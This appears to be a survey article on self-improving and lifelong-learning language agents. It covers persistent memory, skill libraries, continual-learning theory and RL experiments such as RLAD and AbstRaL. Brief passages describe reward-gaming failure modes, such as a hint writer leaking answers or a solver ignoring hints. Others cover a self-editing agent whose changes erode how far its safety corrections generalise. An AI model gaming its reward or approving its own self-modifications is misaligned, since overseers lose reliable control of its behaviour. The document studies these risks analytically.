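# Self-Improving and Lifelong-Learning Language Agents

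## What it means for a language agent to keep learning

A language agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Examples include coding assistants that edit files and run tests, and systems that browse websites or query a company's databases. Developers usually train the model once, and after release it retains nothing from one task to the next. Researchers working on self-improving and lifelong-learning agents try to use earlier tasks to make the agent better at later ones, without damaging abilities it already had.

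### Why an agent starts afresh

An agent has two parts, the weights and the harness. The weights are the numbers inside the model, which are set during training and normally stay fixed after release. The harness is the software around the model. At each step, it assembles the context, the text the model can read while producing its next output, including instructions, tool descriptions and whatever has happened so far. The model replies with an action, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the cycle repeats until the model submits an answer. A trajectory is the record of the whole attempt, including its actions, observations and outcome.

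Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, call the model a "stateless inference engine", meaning that producing an answer does not change its weights. Whatever the agent finds out during a task is stored in the context, which the harness normally clears when the task ends. The agent then loses its discoveries. As Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Agent Memory*, it also loses the record of its mistakes, so it can repeat them.

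*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a test in which an agent has to answer 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews whose layout it has never seen. The database has ten tables covering office products, electronics and musical instruments, and its designers deliberately made them awkward in the ways real databases are. Column names are cryptic (`prc` for price, `ts` for timestamp). Electronics prices are in cents, while the others are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments have no table of categories. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0.

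Question 8 asks how many verified purchases the electronics data contain. An agent that has the relevant facts (electronics is group `g2`, and a 1 in the column `vrf` marks a verified purchase) needs one query. An agent that starts over needs two or three queries to rediscover them, and a similar number of extra queries on later questions.

### The update rule

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write all the ways of avoiding that price in one form:

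(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the weights and s for the persistent state, meaning everything the agent keeps outside its weights from one task to the next, such as notes, skills and logs. The experience e includes the agent's actions, their results and any score or correction that came back. U is the update rule, and the primes mark the values after the update. For an ordinary released agent, U changes nothing. For an agent with a notebook, U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′). Training changes θ and may also use s, for instance to hold old examples. One update can draw on several tasks, and a long task can contain several updates.

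The database agent could save an answer, a fact or a procedure in s. The answer to question 8 would help only if someone asked question 8 again, while the fact that `vrf` marks verified purchases would help with every question about them. Suresh and colleagues, who ran agents on the same 40 questions, print some of the resulting notes. One warns against a particular average because it came to about 52.96 when the correct answer was 96.23. The next agent would know what to avoid but would have to work out the rest. Another note, from a version of the system that could query the database before saving anything, gives the whole procedure: which two tables to join, on which column, which rows to keep and what to average.

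The recipe is an abstraction, a short text or piece of code that captures what several solutions have in common so that the agent can reuse it. An abstraction stored as a procedure to follow or a program to run is a skill, and a skill library is a stored collection from which the agent retrieves what a task needs. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) found the word "skill" applied to six different things in this literature: programs, written lessons, packaged instruction files, small trained additions to the weights, records of past attempts, and labels for what an agent can do. Li treats the last two as borderline cases.

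The agent could also learn through changes to the model's weights, θ. Its developers could train the model on its own successful trajectories, or use reinforcement learning (RL), which makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. The model might then produce the right table name without looking anything up or, more usefully, acquire a habit of checking units before it averages prices. Cai, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning*, call this shift from explicit notes to automatic behaviour "knowledge internalization". According to Ren and colleagues, changes to the weights are slow and expensive but have broad, stable effects, while changes to the harness are quick and easier to undo. An engineer can delete a bad note, but removing a bad habit from the weights usually means going back to an earlier copy of the model.

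### When experience misleads

After question 20, the database changes and the agent is not told. Electronics gains a second price column, `prc_v2`, with updated prices, but keeps the old one. The dates of musical instrument reviews move into separate year and month columns, and 30% of the old timestamps become blank. The attributes table for musical instruments is renamed and loses rows, and a different table now serves its purpose. Such changes, which make some earlier knowledge false, are called concept drift.

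Some of these changes cause errors that the agent notices at once, as when a query uses the old name of a table. Suresh and colleagues show a stored note that still recommended the table `attrs_g3` after that name no longer existed. The old price column is more dangerous, because a query against it runs without error and returns a plausible but outdated number. An agent with no notes would have to inspect the tables again and might well notice both columns, whereas an agent with good notes has every reason to skip that step. An agent that absorbed the old layout into its weights has the same problem, and its error is harder to find.

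If notes cut the queries for a question from three to one, its score under the scoring rule rises from 0.80 to about 0.93. If a stale note then turns a correct three-query answer into a wrong one, the score for that question falls by 0.80, which cancels the gain from six questions.

### Learning, and things that resemble it

Agents often adapt within a single task. After a few queries on question 1, the agent may have worked out that electronics prices are in cents, and it will use that for the rest of the question. If the harness then clears the context, the agent loses this knowledge, and nothing in the update rule has changed.

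Memory that only recalls facts goes a step further, since the agent can say on request which table holds the electronics reviews. Many tests of agent memory check only this kind of recall, by asking the agent about its past interactions. But an agent can retrieve a fact when asked and still fail to apply it, and Zhao and colleagues object that such tests don't show whether the remembered material improves later work.

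To test whether experience improves later tasks, Asawa and colleagues run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once keeping its persistent state from task to task (a stateful run) and once resetting it before each task (a stateless run). The gain on a task is the stateful score minus the stateless score. The comparison is needed because a strong model can score well without learning anything, and scores can rise merely because later questions are easier. Transfer is how experience on one task affects performance on another. It can be good or bad, and the stale price column is an example of bad transfer.

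Recursive self-improvement is an even stronger claim. Zhao and colleagues reserve the term for lasting changes that improve how the system generates, evaluates or carries out further improvements. Suppose that, after its mistake at question 21, the database agent adopts a rule that it must test every note against the live database before saving it. The rule is stored in s, but it changes how the agent will write all its later notes, so in effect it changes U. Adding notes under a fixed procedure does not qualify, however useful the notebook becomes. Ren and colleagues make much the same distinction between object-level skills, which act on the task, and meta-level skills, which edit the agent's own configuration.

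### Plasticity, stability and forgetting

Plasticity is the ability to take in new knowledge, and stability is the ability to keep and use old knowledge. At question 21 the database agent needs plasticity to switch to `prc_v2` and stability to go on treating `g2` as electronics, which is still true. It therefore can't just keep every note or discard the whole notebook.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by later training. Ren and colleagues give two different answers on whether it threatens agents that learn only through notes. In one passage they write that harness updates adapt the agent "without the risks of catastrophic forgetting". In another they write that moving adaptation out of the weights "does not eliminate forgetting" and creates new problems, such as corrupted memories. The two answers can be reconciled. Writing a note doesn't change the weights,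 so the underlying model loses nothing. But the agent can still lose abilities, because its performance also depends on its notes. A careless edit can delete a good note, or so many notes can accumulate that retrieval no longer finds it.

### From 1989 to language agents

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Training on a second task changes those weights to reduce errors on that task, and nothing keeps them at the values the first task needed. During the 1990s, researchers including Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, who worked on lifelong robot learning, set a more ambitious goal than avoiding interference. They wanted a learner to accumulate knowledge, so that what it learned early would make later learning easier.

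The main remedies for deep networks date, in the account of Zhao and colleagues, from 2016 and 2017. Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training data for new ones. Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from the old weights, so that training minimises

L(θ; new data) + λ · Ω(θ, θ_old)

where L is the error on the new data, Ω measures how far the weights have moved (often counting the weights that mattered most for old tasks more heavily), and λ sets the balance between plasticity and stability. Other researchers added fresh parameters for each new task and left the old ones untouched, or used distillation, which trains the updated network to reproduce the old network's outputs. Cai and colleagues complain that much of this work assumes fixed datasets, labelled answers and clear boundaries between tasks. The database agent gets no announcement that a new task has begun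 at question 21.

By 2020, researchers had shown that a large language model could learn a new task from a few examples in its context, without any change to its weights. From 2023, agents began to save such material and reuse it in later tasks. Voyager kept programs it had written while playing Minecraft, and ExpeL kept written lessons drawn from its successes and failures. The literature has since grown fast. Li's audit of work on changing skill libraries contains 2 papers from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

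Recursive self-improvement has a separate and older history. I. J. Good speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules, though it relied heavily on its user to judge the results and discard the bad ones. In 1987, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems that improve their own learning procedures, and in 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. This account comes from Ren and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, which may help explain the prominence of his work in it. EURISKO's weakness remains a problem because a system that changes itself needs a verifier, something that judges whether an attempt succeeded, and good verifiers are often hard to find.

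### Where the surveys disagree

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its weights, context, tools or architecture based on its own trajectories or feedback, with the explicit aim of doing better in future. It also requires that the changes come from experience and have a lasting effect on behaviour, and that the system have some means of exploring or starting to learn on its own initiative. Ren and colleagues do not require initiative, and count an update if the agent's own activity produced the signal behind it and the change outlasts the task.

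If the database agent saves notes on 40 questions that someone else chose, at times set by the harness, it is self-improving by Ren and colleagues' definition. Whether it meets Gao and colleagues' definition is doubtful, because it initiates nothing. Gao and colleagues don't draw a hard line, however. They describe a range from "proto-evolution" to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses and rebuilds itself without human help.

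Definitions also differ on whether improvement within a single task counts. Gao and colleagues give it a separate category. Their examples include Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own draft, even though nothing has to carry over once the draft is finished. Ren and colleagues' formal definition excludes such cases, although their historical chapter calls on-the-fly revision "short-horizon self-improvement". The formal definition is the more useful of the two for experiments, because a reset between tasks is enough to test whether an agent meets it.

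Zhao and colleagues grade agents by how much they decide for themselves, in five cumulative tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| T1 | Learns by predefined rules that fix what it keeps and when it updates |
| T2 | Makes those decisions itself, within a given family of tasks, and checks and revises what it has learned |
| T3 | Carries its way of learning into unfamiliar domains without a new human-designed procedure |
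| T4 | Designs its own investigations into a research problem that someone else has set |
| T5 | Chooses its own research problems and revises its agenda as results come in |

A harness that automatically saved every successful database query would be T1. Zhao and colleagues see T1 behaviour, with early signs of T2, in commercial agents such as Claude Cowork and Codex. The tiers measure autonomy rather than gain, so that T1 harness could easily outscore a T2 agent that chose the wrong things to save.

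### Kinds of evidence

Claims that an agent learns can rest on theory, controlled experiments, or ablation studies. Theory can show when storing an abstraction should help and what no learner can do, provided its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments compare an agent that uses a particular update rule with the same agent without it, to show whether the rule helps under those conditions. Even a clear improvement doesn't identify the cause, because an agent with a notebook also has more text to read and often uses more computation. Ablation studies test possible causes by removing or scrambling one ingredient at a time. If the database agent does equally well with somebody else's irrelevant notes, the improvement didn't come from what its own notes said.

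Benchmarks built on a task stream, an ordered sequence of tasks given to the same agent, can show whether gains build up and whether they survive a change like the one after question 20, but their length limits what they can show. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that a run of 40 questions mostly captures the period when the agent is still exploring. Its own test runs for 174 questions and scores learning on the last 40. Observing deployed agents can reveal what happens in real work over far longer periods, but it gives weak evidence about causes because there is seldom a memoryless copy doing the same jobs for comparison. Safety tests before and after learning check what else changed along with the score, such as whether an agent that used to refuse a harmful request still refuses it after a month of taking notes.

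## Theory of when abstractions pay and what limits continued learning

The database agent can save a query procedure and reuse it, but every stored procedure takes up space, and many are never useful. Theoretical results give conditions under which storing one is worthwhile. They also bound what a learner can gain from related tasks and from its own judgement, and what it must remember to keep its old abilities. Most of these results concern simpler learners than language agents.

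### Abstraction as compression

Suppose the same 12-token fragment appears in several programs. A programmer could store it once in a library, using 13 tokens including its name, and replace each copy with a 2-token call. Each call saves 10 tokens, so u calls save 10u − 13 tokens overall. The library saves 187 tokens if 20 programs each use the fragment once, but adds 3 tokens if only one does.

The general rule is to choose the library L that minimises

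size(L) + Σ size(solution to task x, written with L)

The first term discourages storing everything and the second discourages storing nothing. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, derive the rule from probability. They treat shorter libraries and shorter programs as more probable in advance, so the most probable library given the solved tasks minimises

−log P(L) − Σ log [P(x | ρ) · P(ρ | L)]

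where ρ is the program that solves task x. For tasks given as inputs and outputs, P(x | ρ) is 1 if the program produces the right outputs and 0 otherwise. Among correct programs, only length matters.

DreamCoder learns in a repeating cycle of three phases. In the wake phase, a neural network estimates which programs are likely to solve each task, and the system tries them in order of probability. In the abstraction phase, the system looks for common parts in the solutions and adds those that reduce the total description length to its library. It has to rewrite the programs first, because shared structure is often hidden. For example, a program that doubles every number in a list and one that subtracts 1 from every number look quite different in the starting language, but after rewriting, both contain `map`, which applies an operation to each element. In the dreaming phase, the system trains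 its network on a mixture of past solutions and invented problems, because 100 to 200 real tasks are too few. It invents the problems by running random programs from the library.

Abstractions learned in one cycle become parts of abstractions learned later. Working on lists, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then its nth largest element, and finally to sort it. The sorting program takes five calls with the learned library, and DreamCoder found it in under 10 minutes. The same program takes 32 calls in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to find it. With 10 minutes allowed for each of 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after.

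Search effort grows roughly as breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With 10 functions, a 12-call program is one of 10¹² candidates. Adding an eleventh function that shortens the program to 2 calls leaves 11², or 121, candidates. If the new function doesn't help, the search grows to 11¹² candidates, about three times its original size, and ten useless functions make it about 4,000 times as large. So a library can slow the search even when storage is not a constraint. DreamCoder's network limits this growth by ruling out most functions at each step.

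*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stitch, a tool that optimises the same compression objective faster. Stitch starts from partial patterns such as "3 + ?" and fills in the gaps. Filling a gap cannot increase the number of places where a pattern fits, so the total size of the code at those places is an upper limit on what any completed version could save. Stitch drops the pattern if it has already found an abstraction that saves more than this limit. It runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression step and produces libraries of comparable or better quality.

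However, short code isn't always easy for a language model to use. *LILO* (Grand, Wong et al., 2023) gave Stitch's abstractions, which have names like `fn_42`, to Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. On string-editing tasks, Codex solved 76% on average without a library and 53% with Stitch's library. When another model wrote names and descriptions for the functions, Codex solved 63%. The full system, which adds a conventional program search, reached 77%, but so did Codex with the same search and no library. The full system did better on drawing tasks, averaging 49% against 38%, though results varied widely between runs. Newer models may cope better with obscure names. Still, the number of tokens in a call is a poor measure of how easy a function is to use if the model can't tell when to call it.

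Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSmith*, apply the same accounting to an agent's context. Suppose k skills each contain the same ℓ tokens of instructions, and a developer moves these into a tool. The tool's code stays outside the context, but each skill now needs a call of length ℓ_δ, and the agent needs a description of length ℓ_d. The move saves space when

ℓ > ℓ_δ + ℓ_d / k

If a 2-token call replaces 12 tokens of instructions and the abstraction needs a 13-token description, it saves tokens once at least two skills share it. But the formula divides the description among all k skills. On a task that loads only one of them, the agent reads 15 tokens instead of 12.

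All these calculations count existing solutions, but an abstraction's benefit depends on future ones. This weakness matters, since *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found almost no reuse in two systems that built libraries for mathematics. RLAD, a more recent training method, rewards abstractions for helping a model solve problems instead of counting tokens.

### Shared structure across tasks

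*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) analyses how many tasks a learner must see before what it has extracted works on new ones. It assumes that tasks are drawn independently at random from one fixed distribution and that each comes with a set of examples. The learner chooses a hypothesis space, which is the set of candidate solutions it will consider for every task. In handwriting recognition, for example, one task is to tell A from everything else, and another is to do the same for B. A step that straightens and centres each image narrows the candidates for all these tasks.

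Baxter shows that the number of examples needed per task falls roughly as

a + b/n

where n is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already knew the shared structure, and b is the cost of finding that structure. For a neural network with k shared features, computed by a part of the network with W weights, the formula becomes k + W/n, leaving out constants and the terms for accuracy and confidence. If k = 10 and W = 1,000, one task needs 1,010 examples, ten tasks need 110 each, and a hundred need 20 each. The total still rises, from 1,010 to 1,100 to 2,000, but each extra task becomes cheap. For networks that give yes-or-no answers, Baxter also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so in the worst case no method does much better.

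Tasks are "related" here if one of the hypothesis spaces available to the learner contains good solutions to most of the tasks that the environment produces, even if the tasks don't look alike. If no such space is available, more tasks won't help, because even the best available space will lack good solutions. If there is no shared structure to find (W = 0), each task needs k examples, however many tasks the learner sees.

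Baxter's upper bound requires a number of training tasks proportional to W, about 1,000 in this example, to guarantee good features for new tasks. That is probably too pessimistic. In one experiment Baxter cites, features learned from 400 Japanese characters worked for some 2,600 others, although the features had several hundred thousand parameters. The guarantee also applies only to the average error across tasks, so with an average error of 5%, one task in ten could have an error of 50%.

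The database agent's first 20 questions fit the assumption of a fixed distribution fairly well, since they all depend on the same table layout. When the layout changes, that assumption fails, and the bound no longer applies to question 21.

### Training on self-judged outputs

DreamCoder can check a program by running it, but a language model often has no such test for its outputs, so developers may let it judge its own attempts and train it on those it approves. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the generation-verification gap to measure what this can achieve. The gap is the average quality of the outputs after the model has filtered them minus the average quality before.

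Suppose a model writes 100 answers and 40 are right. If it approves 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong. Accuracy among the answers it keeps is 64%, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it approves 80% of both kinds, accuracy stays at 40% and the gap is zero. Training then has to reproduce the filtered quality in the model itself, which gives

improvement ≥ gap − ε

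where ε is the error made in that copying step.

Song and colleagues measured the gap in several families of open models. On trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 answered 41% correctly and filtering added less than one point, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved 9% and filtering added 17 points. Smaller versions gained nothing on Sudoku, so even a mechanical task like verifying a finished grid can be beyond a particular model's ability.

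Repeating the process brought the gap close to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model. After several rounds, answers were also less varied, and there were fewer questions on which at least one of many attempts was right, perhaps because the models had rejected correct but unusual answers. Some of the apparent improvement came from two models learning to put their answers in the required format, not from better reasoning. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and under some methods of verification, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with pretraining compute. Current models may therefore manage tasks that these could not, but the inequality holds for any model.

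Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model can improve without outside information because it already contains knowledge that is hard to extract. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, it splits evenly between two endings, so each complete response has a probability of 0.30. After B, it reaches one ending 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. A model that always takes the most likely next step will choose A and miss its most probable response. Scoring a finished response is easy because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of its steps, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning that no known method is efficient on every instance.

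Huang and colleagues define "sharpening" as training that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest. In the simplest version, the model samples N responses to each prompt and is trained on the one to which it assigns the highest probability. In tests of seven models on six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat picking the most probable token at each step, even without training.

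Sharpening helps only if the model's top-ranked response is a good one. If method B leads to a wrong answer, sharpening makes the model more consistently wrong. The top-ranked response must also appear among the samples, which is called coverage. A response with probability 0.36 appears about once in three samples, but one with probability one in a million takes about a million samples to appear. Huang and colleagues prove that the sample-and-filter method is optimal in the worst case when coverage is good enough, and that RL with deliberate exploration can succeed without such coverage.

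A model can therefore become more reliable at things it already does occasionally and can recognise as good. But the database agent could learn that a column named `prc_v2` exists only by getting that information from outside, such as from a query, and not by judging its own outputs. Agents that learn from query results, failed tests or users' corrections keep getting new information, so the limit on sharpening applies only when all of the model's feedback comes from itself.

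### Forgetting with a single weight

Take a model with one weight, w, and two tasks whose losses are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². Training on the first task brings w to 1, where its loss is 0. Training on the second alone then moves w to −1, which raises the first task's loss from 0 to 4. A learner that had both tasks in front of it would minimise the sum, 2w² + 2, and settle at w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each. One unit of the damage to the first task thus reflects a real conflict between the tasks, and the other three come from learning them one after the other. (Experiments on language models also link forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original behaviour.)

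The penalty described earlier, which discourages movement away from the old weights, can repair this. Adding λ(w − 1)² to the second loss gives w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), which equals the joint optimum of 0 when λ = 1. This works because the penalty here is identical to the first task's loss, so the learner has kept a complete record of the old task. In a large network, the penalty only approximates the old loss, and usually does so poorly far from the old weights.

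*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe, 2020) generalizes this using set theory. Each task has a set of weights that perform acceptably on it. An optimal continual learner must always find weights acceptable for every task so far, if any exist. In the example, if a loss of up to 1 is acceptable, the first task allows any w from 0 to 2, the second allows −2 to 0, and only w = 0 satisfies both. A learner that remembers only its current weight, w = 1, can't determine that 0 is acceptable for the first task and −0.1 is not.

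Two numbers are enough to record an interval, but with millions of weights, the set of acceptable weights for each task can have almost any shape. The learner can't tell in advance which part of the boundary will matter for a future task, so optimal learning requires perfect memory of the past. Finding weights that are acceptable for every task is also NP-hard in general. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that practical methods are shortcuts for a problem that can't be solved efficiently in every case. They also think the result explains why methods that store old examples have generally beaten methods that only penalise changes to the weights. However, this is a worst-case result and doesn't show that forgetting must be severe on ordinary tasks.

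An agent with persistent state can instead store w = 1 for the first task and w = −1 for the second, then load the right value each time, for a loss of 0 on both. It needs space for every value and must recognise which task it is facing.

### Agents that change how they learn

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers an agent that can rewrite its own learning procedure, which has stayed fixed in the work discussed so far. Like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, the agent makes a change only after proving that it will help. Here, that means proving that the change will immediately raise the agent's utility, the internal score it uses to judge such changes. But a change can raise utility and still weaken the agent's ability to learn from examples.

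Suppose an agent flags suspicious payments using a single threshold on the amount, and classifies 95 of 100 known payments correctly. It considers replacing the threshold with a table of the correct answers for all 100. If its utility is the score on those payments, it can prove that the table is better, because the table scores 100. But the table can't classify new payments, and each later correction to it fixes only one payment.

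The threshold generalises because it can fit very few patterns, so a good score on 100 cases is evidence of a real regularity. The same score from a table is not, because a table can fit any pattern. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) states more generally that guarantees covering every data distribution survive self-editing only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of all the models the agent could reach. The paper applies this to safety training, which also relies on a finite number of corrections. An agent that has edited itself past the limit might obey each correction but fail to extend it to similar cases.

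An agent that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn, however. Large neural networks can memorise random labels and still generalise well on real data, which capacity alone does not easily explain. In the payments example, testing the proposed change on unseen cases would be enough to reject it. The result is best read as an argument against letting an agent approve its own changes based on a score it has already optimised.

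### What the theorems leave out

Knoblauch and colleagues assume that an agent must still perform well on every past task. This assumption is wrong for the database agent after question 20, when some earlier answers are out of date. A real agent has to decide which parts of its experience are still true, and none of these theorems models that decision.

The compression objective does not account for errors. If the 12-token fragment contains an error, storing it once still saves 187 tokens, but all 20 programs fail together. One correction then repairs all 20. Which effect matters more depends on how quickly someone notices the error.

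Baxter also assumes that examples arrive at random, whereas the database agent chooses its own queries, partly based on its notes. The bounds leave out constants and assume a learner with no general knowledge, while a language model has seen thousands of database layouts before its first question. Baxter's formula gives good reason to expect fewer queries per question as related questions accumulate, but we can't use it to tell whether 40 questions are enough for the difference to show.

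## Experiments that train models to write abstractions

Compression-based methods score an abstraction by how much it shortens existing solutions. A more direct measure is whether a solver solves more problems when given the abstraction. If the solver's success is used as the RL reward, the model that writes abstractions can learn which ones are useful.

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to mathematics by training two language models together. One reads a problem and writes a hint, such as a technique, an intermediate result or a warning about a common mistake. The other reads the problem and the hint and writes a solution. The solver was Qwen3-1.7B, an open Alibaba model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

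### How a hint earns its reward

Call the problem x and the hint z. A hint counts as good if

average accuracy on x with z > average accuracy on x without z

where each average covers many sampled solutions. Suppose the solver gets a problem right in 30% of its attempts alone, in 50% with hint A and in 25% with hint B. Hint A passes the test and hint B fails, however sensible B looks.

In the simplest version of the training, the solver earns 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The hint writer earns

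r(x, z) = the solver's average accuracy on x when it has z

so A earns 0.50 and B earns 0.25. This reward is the accuracy itself, not the improvement. When the model compares hints for the same problem, that makes no difference to their ranking. But on an easy problem that the solver gets right 95% of the time anyway, even an empty remark earns about 0.95.

Qu and colleagues describe several ways this scheme can fail. The hint writer may solve the problem itself and put the answer in the hint, which earns a high reward without producing an abstraction. If the solver is so strong that it always succeeds, or so weak that it always fails, every hint earns the same reward, so the hint writer has nothing to learn from. The solver may also learn to ignore hints, because a correct solution earns full reward whether or not the solver used the hint.

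To prevent leaks, the researchers instruct the hint writer not to reveal the solution and have another model check for the answer. To stop the solver ignoring hints, they mix in training problems that come without one, and change the solver's reward to

r = 0 if there is no hint; otherwise 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one

Problems without a hint give the solver no reward, but they still affect training because the training also penalises the solver for moving away from its original behaviour. On these problems, that penalty is the only pressure, so it discourages any change. On problems with a hint, the solver can get more reward by changing. To behave differently in the two cases, it has to take account of the hint.

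### Starting from a stronger model's hints

RL can reinforce good hints only if the model already writes some. In early trials on school mathematics, hints did not help most combinations of hint writer and solver. They helped consistently only when OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini wrote them, they were long and detailed, and the solver was capable enough to follow them.

Qu and colleagues therefore trained the hint writer to imitate example hints before RL began. Qwen3 models wrote several solutions to each problem, and o4-mini summarised the useful patterns in those solutions as hints. To check that the hints didn't leak answers, the researchers gave a model the hints without the problems, and it never produced a correct answer in 16 attempts. For training, they kept only hints that improved the success of GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker OpenAI model.

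The leak check would catch a hint that states the answer, but not one that gives every step except the last. After RL, a larger share of the hints were procedures that the solver could follow without further insight. Such hints may be good abstractions, but they also shift some of the reasoning from the solver to the hint writer.

### A hint about divisors

In one of the paper's examples, the problem is to find the probability that a randomly chosen set of divisors of 2025 is non-empty and has 2025 as its least common multiple. The hint is to describe each divisor by the exponents in its prime factorization. The least common multiple is then 2025 if, for each prime, the largest exponent in the set equals the exponent in 2025.

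Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², every divisor has the form 3ᵃ × 5ᵇ, with a from 0 to 4 and b from 0 to 2. That makes 15 divisors and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible sets. By the hint's rule, a set qualifies if it contains at least one divisor with a = 4 and at least one with b = 2. The divisor 2025 satisfies both conditions.

It is easier to count the sets that fail. Twelve divisors have a below 4, so 2¹² = 4,096 sets fail the first condition. Ten have b below 2, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets fail the second. Eight divisors have both exponents below the maximum, so 2⁸ = 256 sets fail both conditions and appear in both counts. The number of qualifying sets is

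32,768 − 4,096 − 1,024 + 256 = 27,904

and the probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, or about 85%.

The hint mentions neither 2025 nor this way of counting. Its example with the primes 2 and 5 is also wrong, because no set of the exponents it lists could produce the least common multiple it names. The solver, which called the hint a "cheatsheet" in its working, applied the general rule correctly to 3 and 5. A reward based on the solver's accuracy does little to train the hint writer to correct errors that the solver can ignore.

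### Results on competition mathematics

Qu and colleagues tested their method mainly on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. They compared it with DAPO, a standard RL method for reasoning, which they ran on the same training problems without hints. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Solver | No hint | Average over four hints | Best of four hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before RL | 33.75 | 36.25 | 40.00 |
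| After DAPO | 37.92 | 34.90 | 39.79 |
| After RLAD | 38.04 | 42.45 | 48.33 |

The paper claims an average improvement of 44% over DAPO on AIME 2025, but that doesn't follow from these figures. The increase from 37.92% to 42.45% is 4.5 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. With the best of four hints, the relative gain is 27%. The closest comparison, between RLAD's best of four and the solver before any RL, gives a relative gain of 43%. A user facing a new problem couldn't pick the best hint, because that requires knowing which solutions are correct.

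The bottom row gives the clearest evidence that hints help, because the solver's weights are the same throughout. Adding hints raised its accuracy by 4.4 points, or between one and two questions on a 30-question exam. On two other sets of problems, the gain was just over one point. But on the easier AMC 2023 competition, hints lowered the untrained solver's accuracy from 86.4% to 78.0%, so a model may have to learn how to use them.

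Much of RLAD's advantage depends on training the solver on easy problems before medium ones. Without this ordering, accuracy with hints was 37.50%, slightly below DAPO without hints. The comparison with DAPO is therefore fair only if DAPO had the same ordering. Qu and colleagues call it critical to give zero reward to solutions written without a hint, but doing so raised accuracy only from 36.51% to 37.50%.

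Hints might help only because they lead to more attempts, so Qu and colleagues also compared the methods with equal numbers of solutions. The model trained with DAPO wrote 256 solutions to each problem, while RLAD produced 16 hints per problem and 16 solutions per hint. At least one solution was correct for 65% of problems with DAPO and 71% with RLAD. With 65,536 solutions per problem, these figures rose to 82% and 87%. Solutions based on different hints were also more varied than solutions written without hints, which suggests that the hints led the solver to try different approaches. But this measure counts a problem as solved even if only one attempt in thousands is correct, so the success rates are useful mainly when there is a way to identify the correct answer.

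The trained hint writer also helped a much stronger solver, o4-mini, whose accuracy rose from 80.38% to 85.83% with the hints. Qu and colleagues present this as a weaker model helping a stronger one, but the weaker model had learned to write hints by imitating o4-mini. Some of the gain may therefore come from hints that restate o4-mini's own methods in a convenient form.

The main limitation for lifelong learning is that RLAD writes each hint for one problem and then discards it. The agent has no persistent state, so the hint about exponents is unavailable for the next divisor problem. The study therefore can't show whether abstractions accumulate, or whether the model could find the right one among thousands.

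In a side experiment that comes closer to reuse, Qu and colleagues had o4-mini write general advice for 37 classification tasks, such as identifying edible mushrooms, and gave it to GPT-4o-mini to use on unseen cases. Average accuracy rose from 50% to 68%, but results varied. On a task about whether water is safe to drink, accuracy fell from 65% to 38%. The advice came from prompting, without RL.

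### Replacing numbers with symbols

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) used a narrower kind of abstraction in *AbstRaL*. They were concerned that small models often solve a school mathematics problem but fail when someone changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant fact, so they trained models to find the formula behind a problem before calculating anything.

Suppose Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older. The first step replaces the numbers with symbols, `in0` and `in1`. The trained model then reasons about the symbols and writes `out0 = in0 + in1`. A program extracts this formula, puts the numbers back and calculates 14. The model's reasoning would be the same if Li were 47.

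Training began with imitation of worked solutions that a larger model had rewritten in symbols. In the RL stage that followed, the model earned one reward if its formula gave the right answer and another for resemblance to a reference formula:

r = r_max × (1 − edits needed / length of the longer formula)

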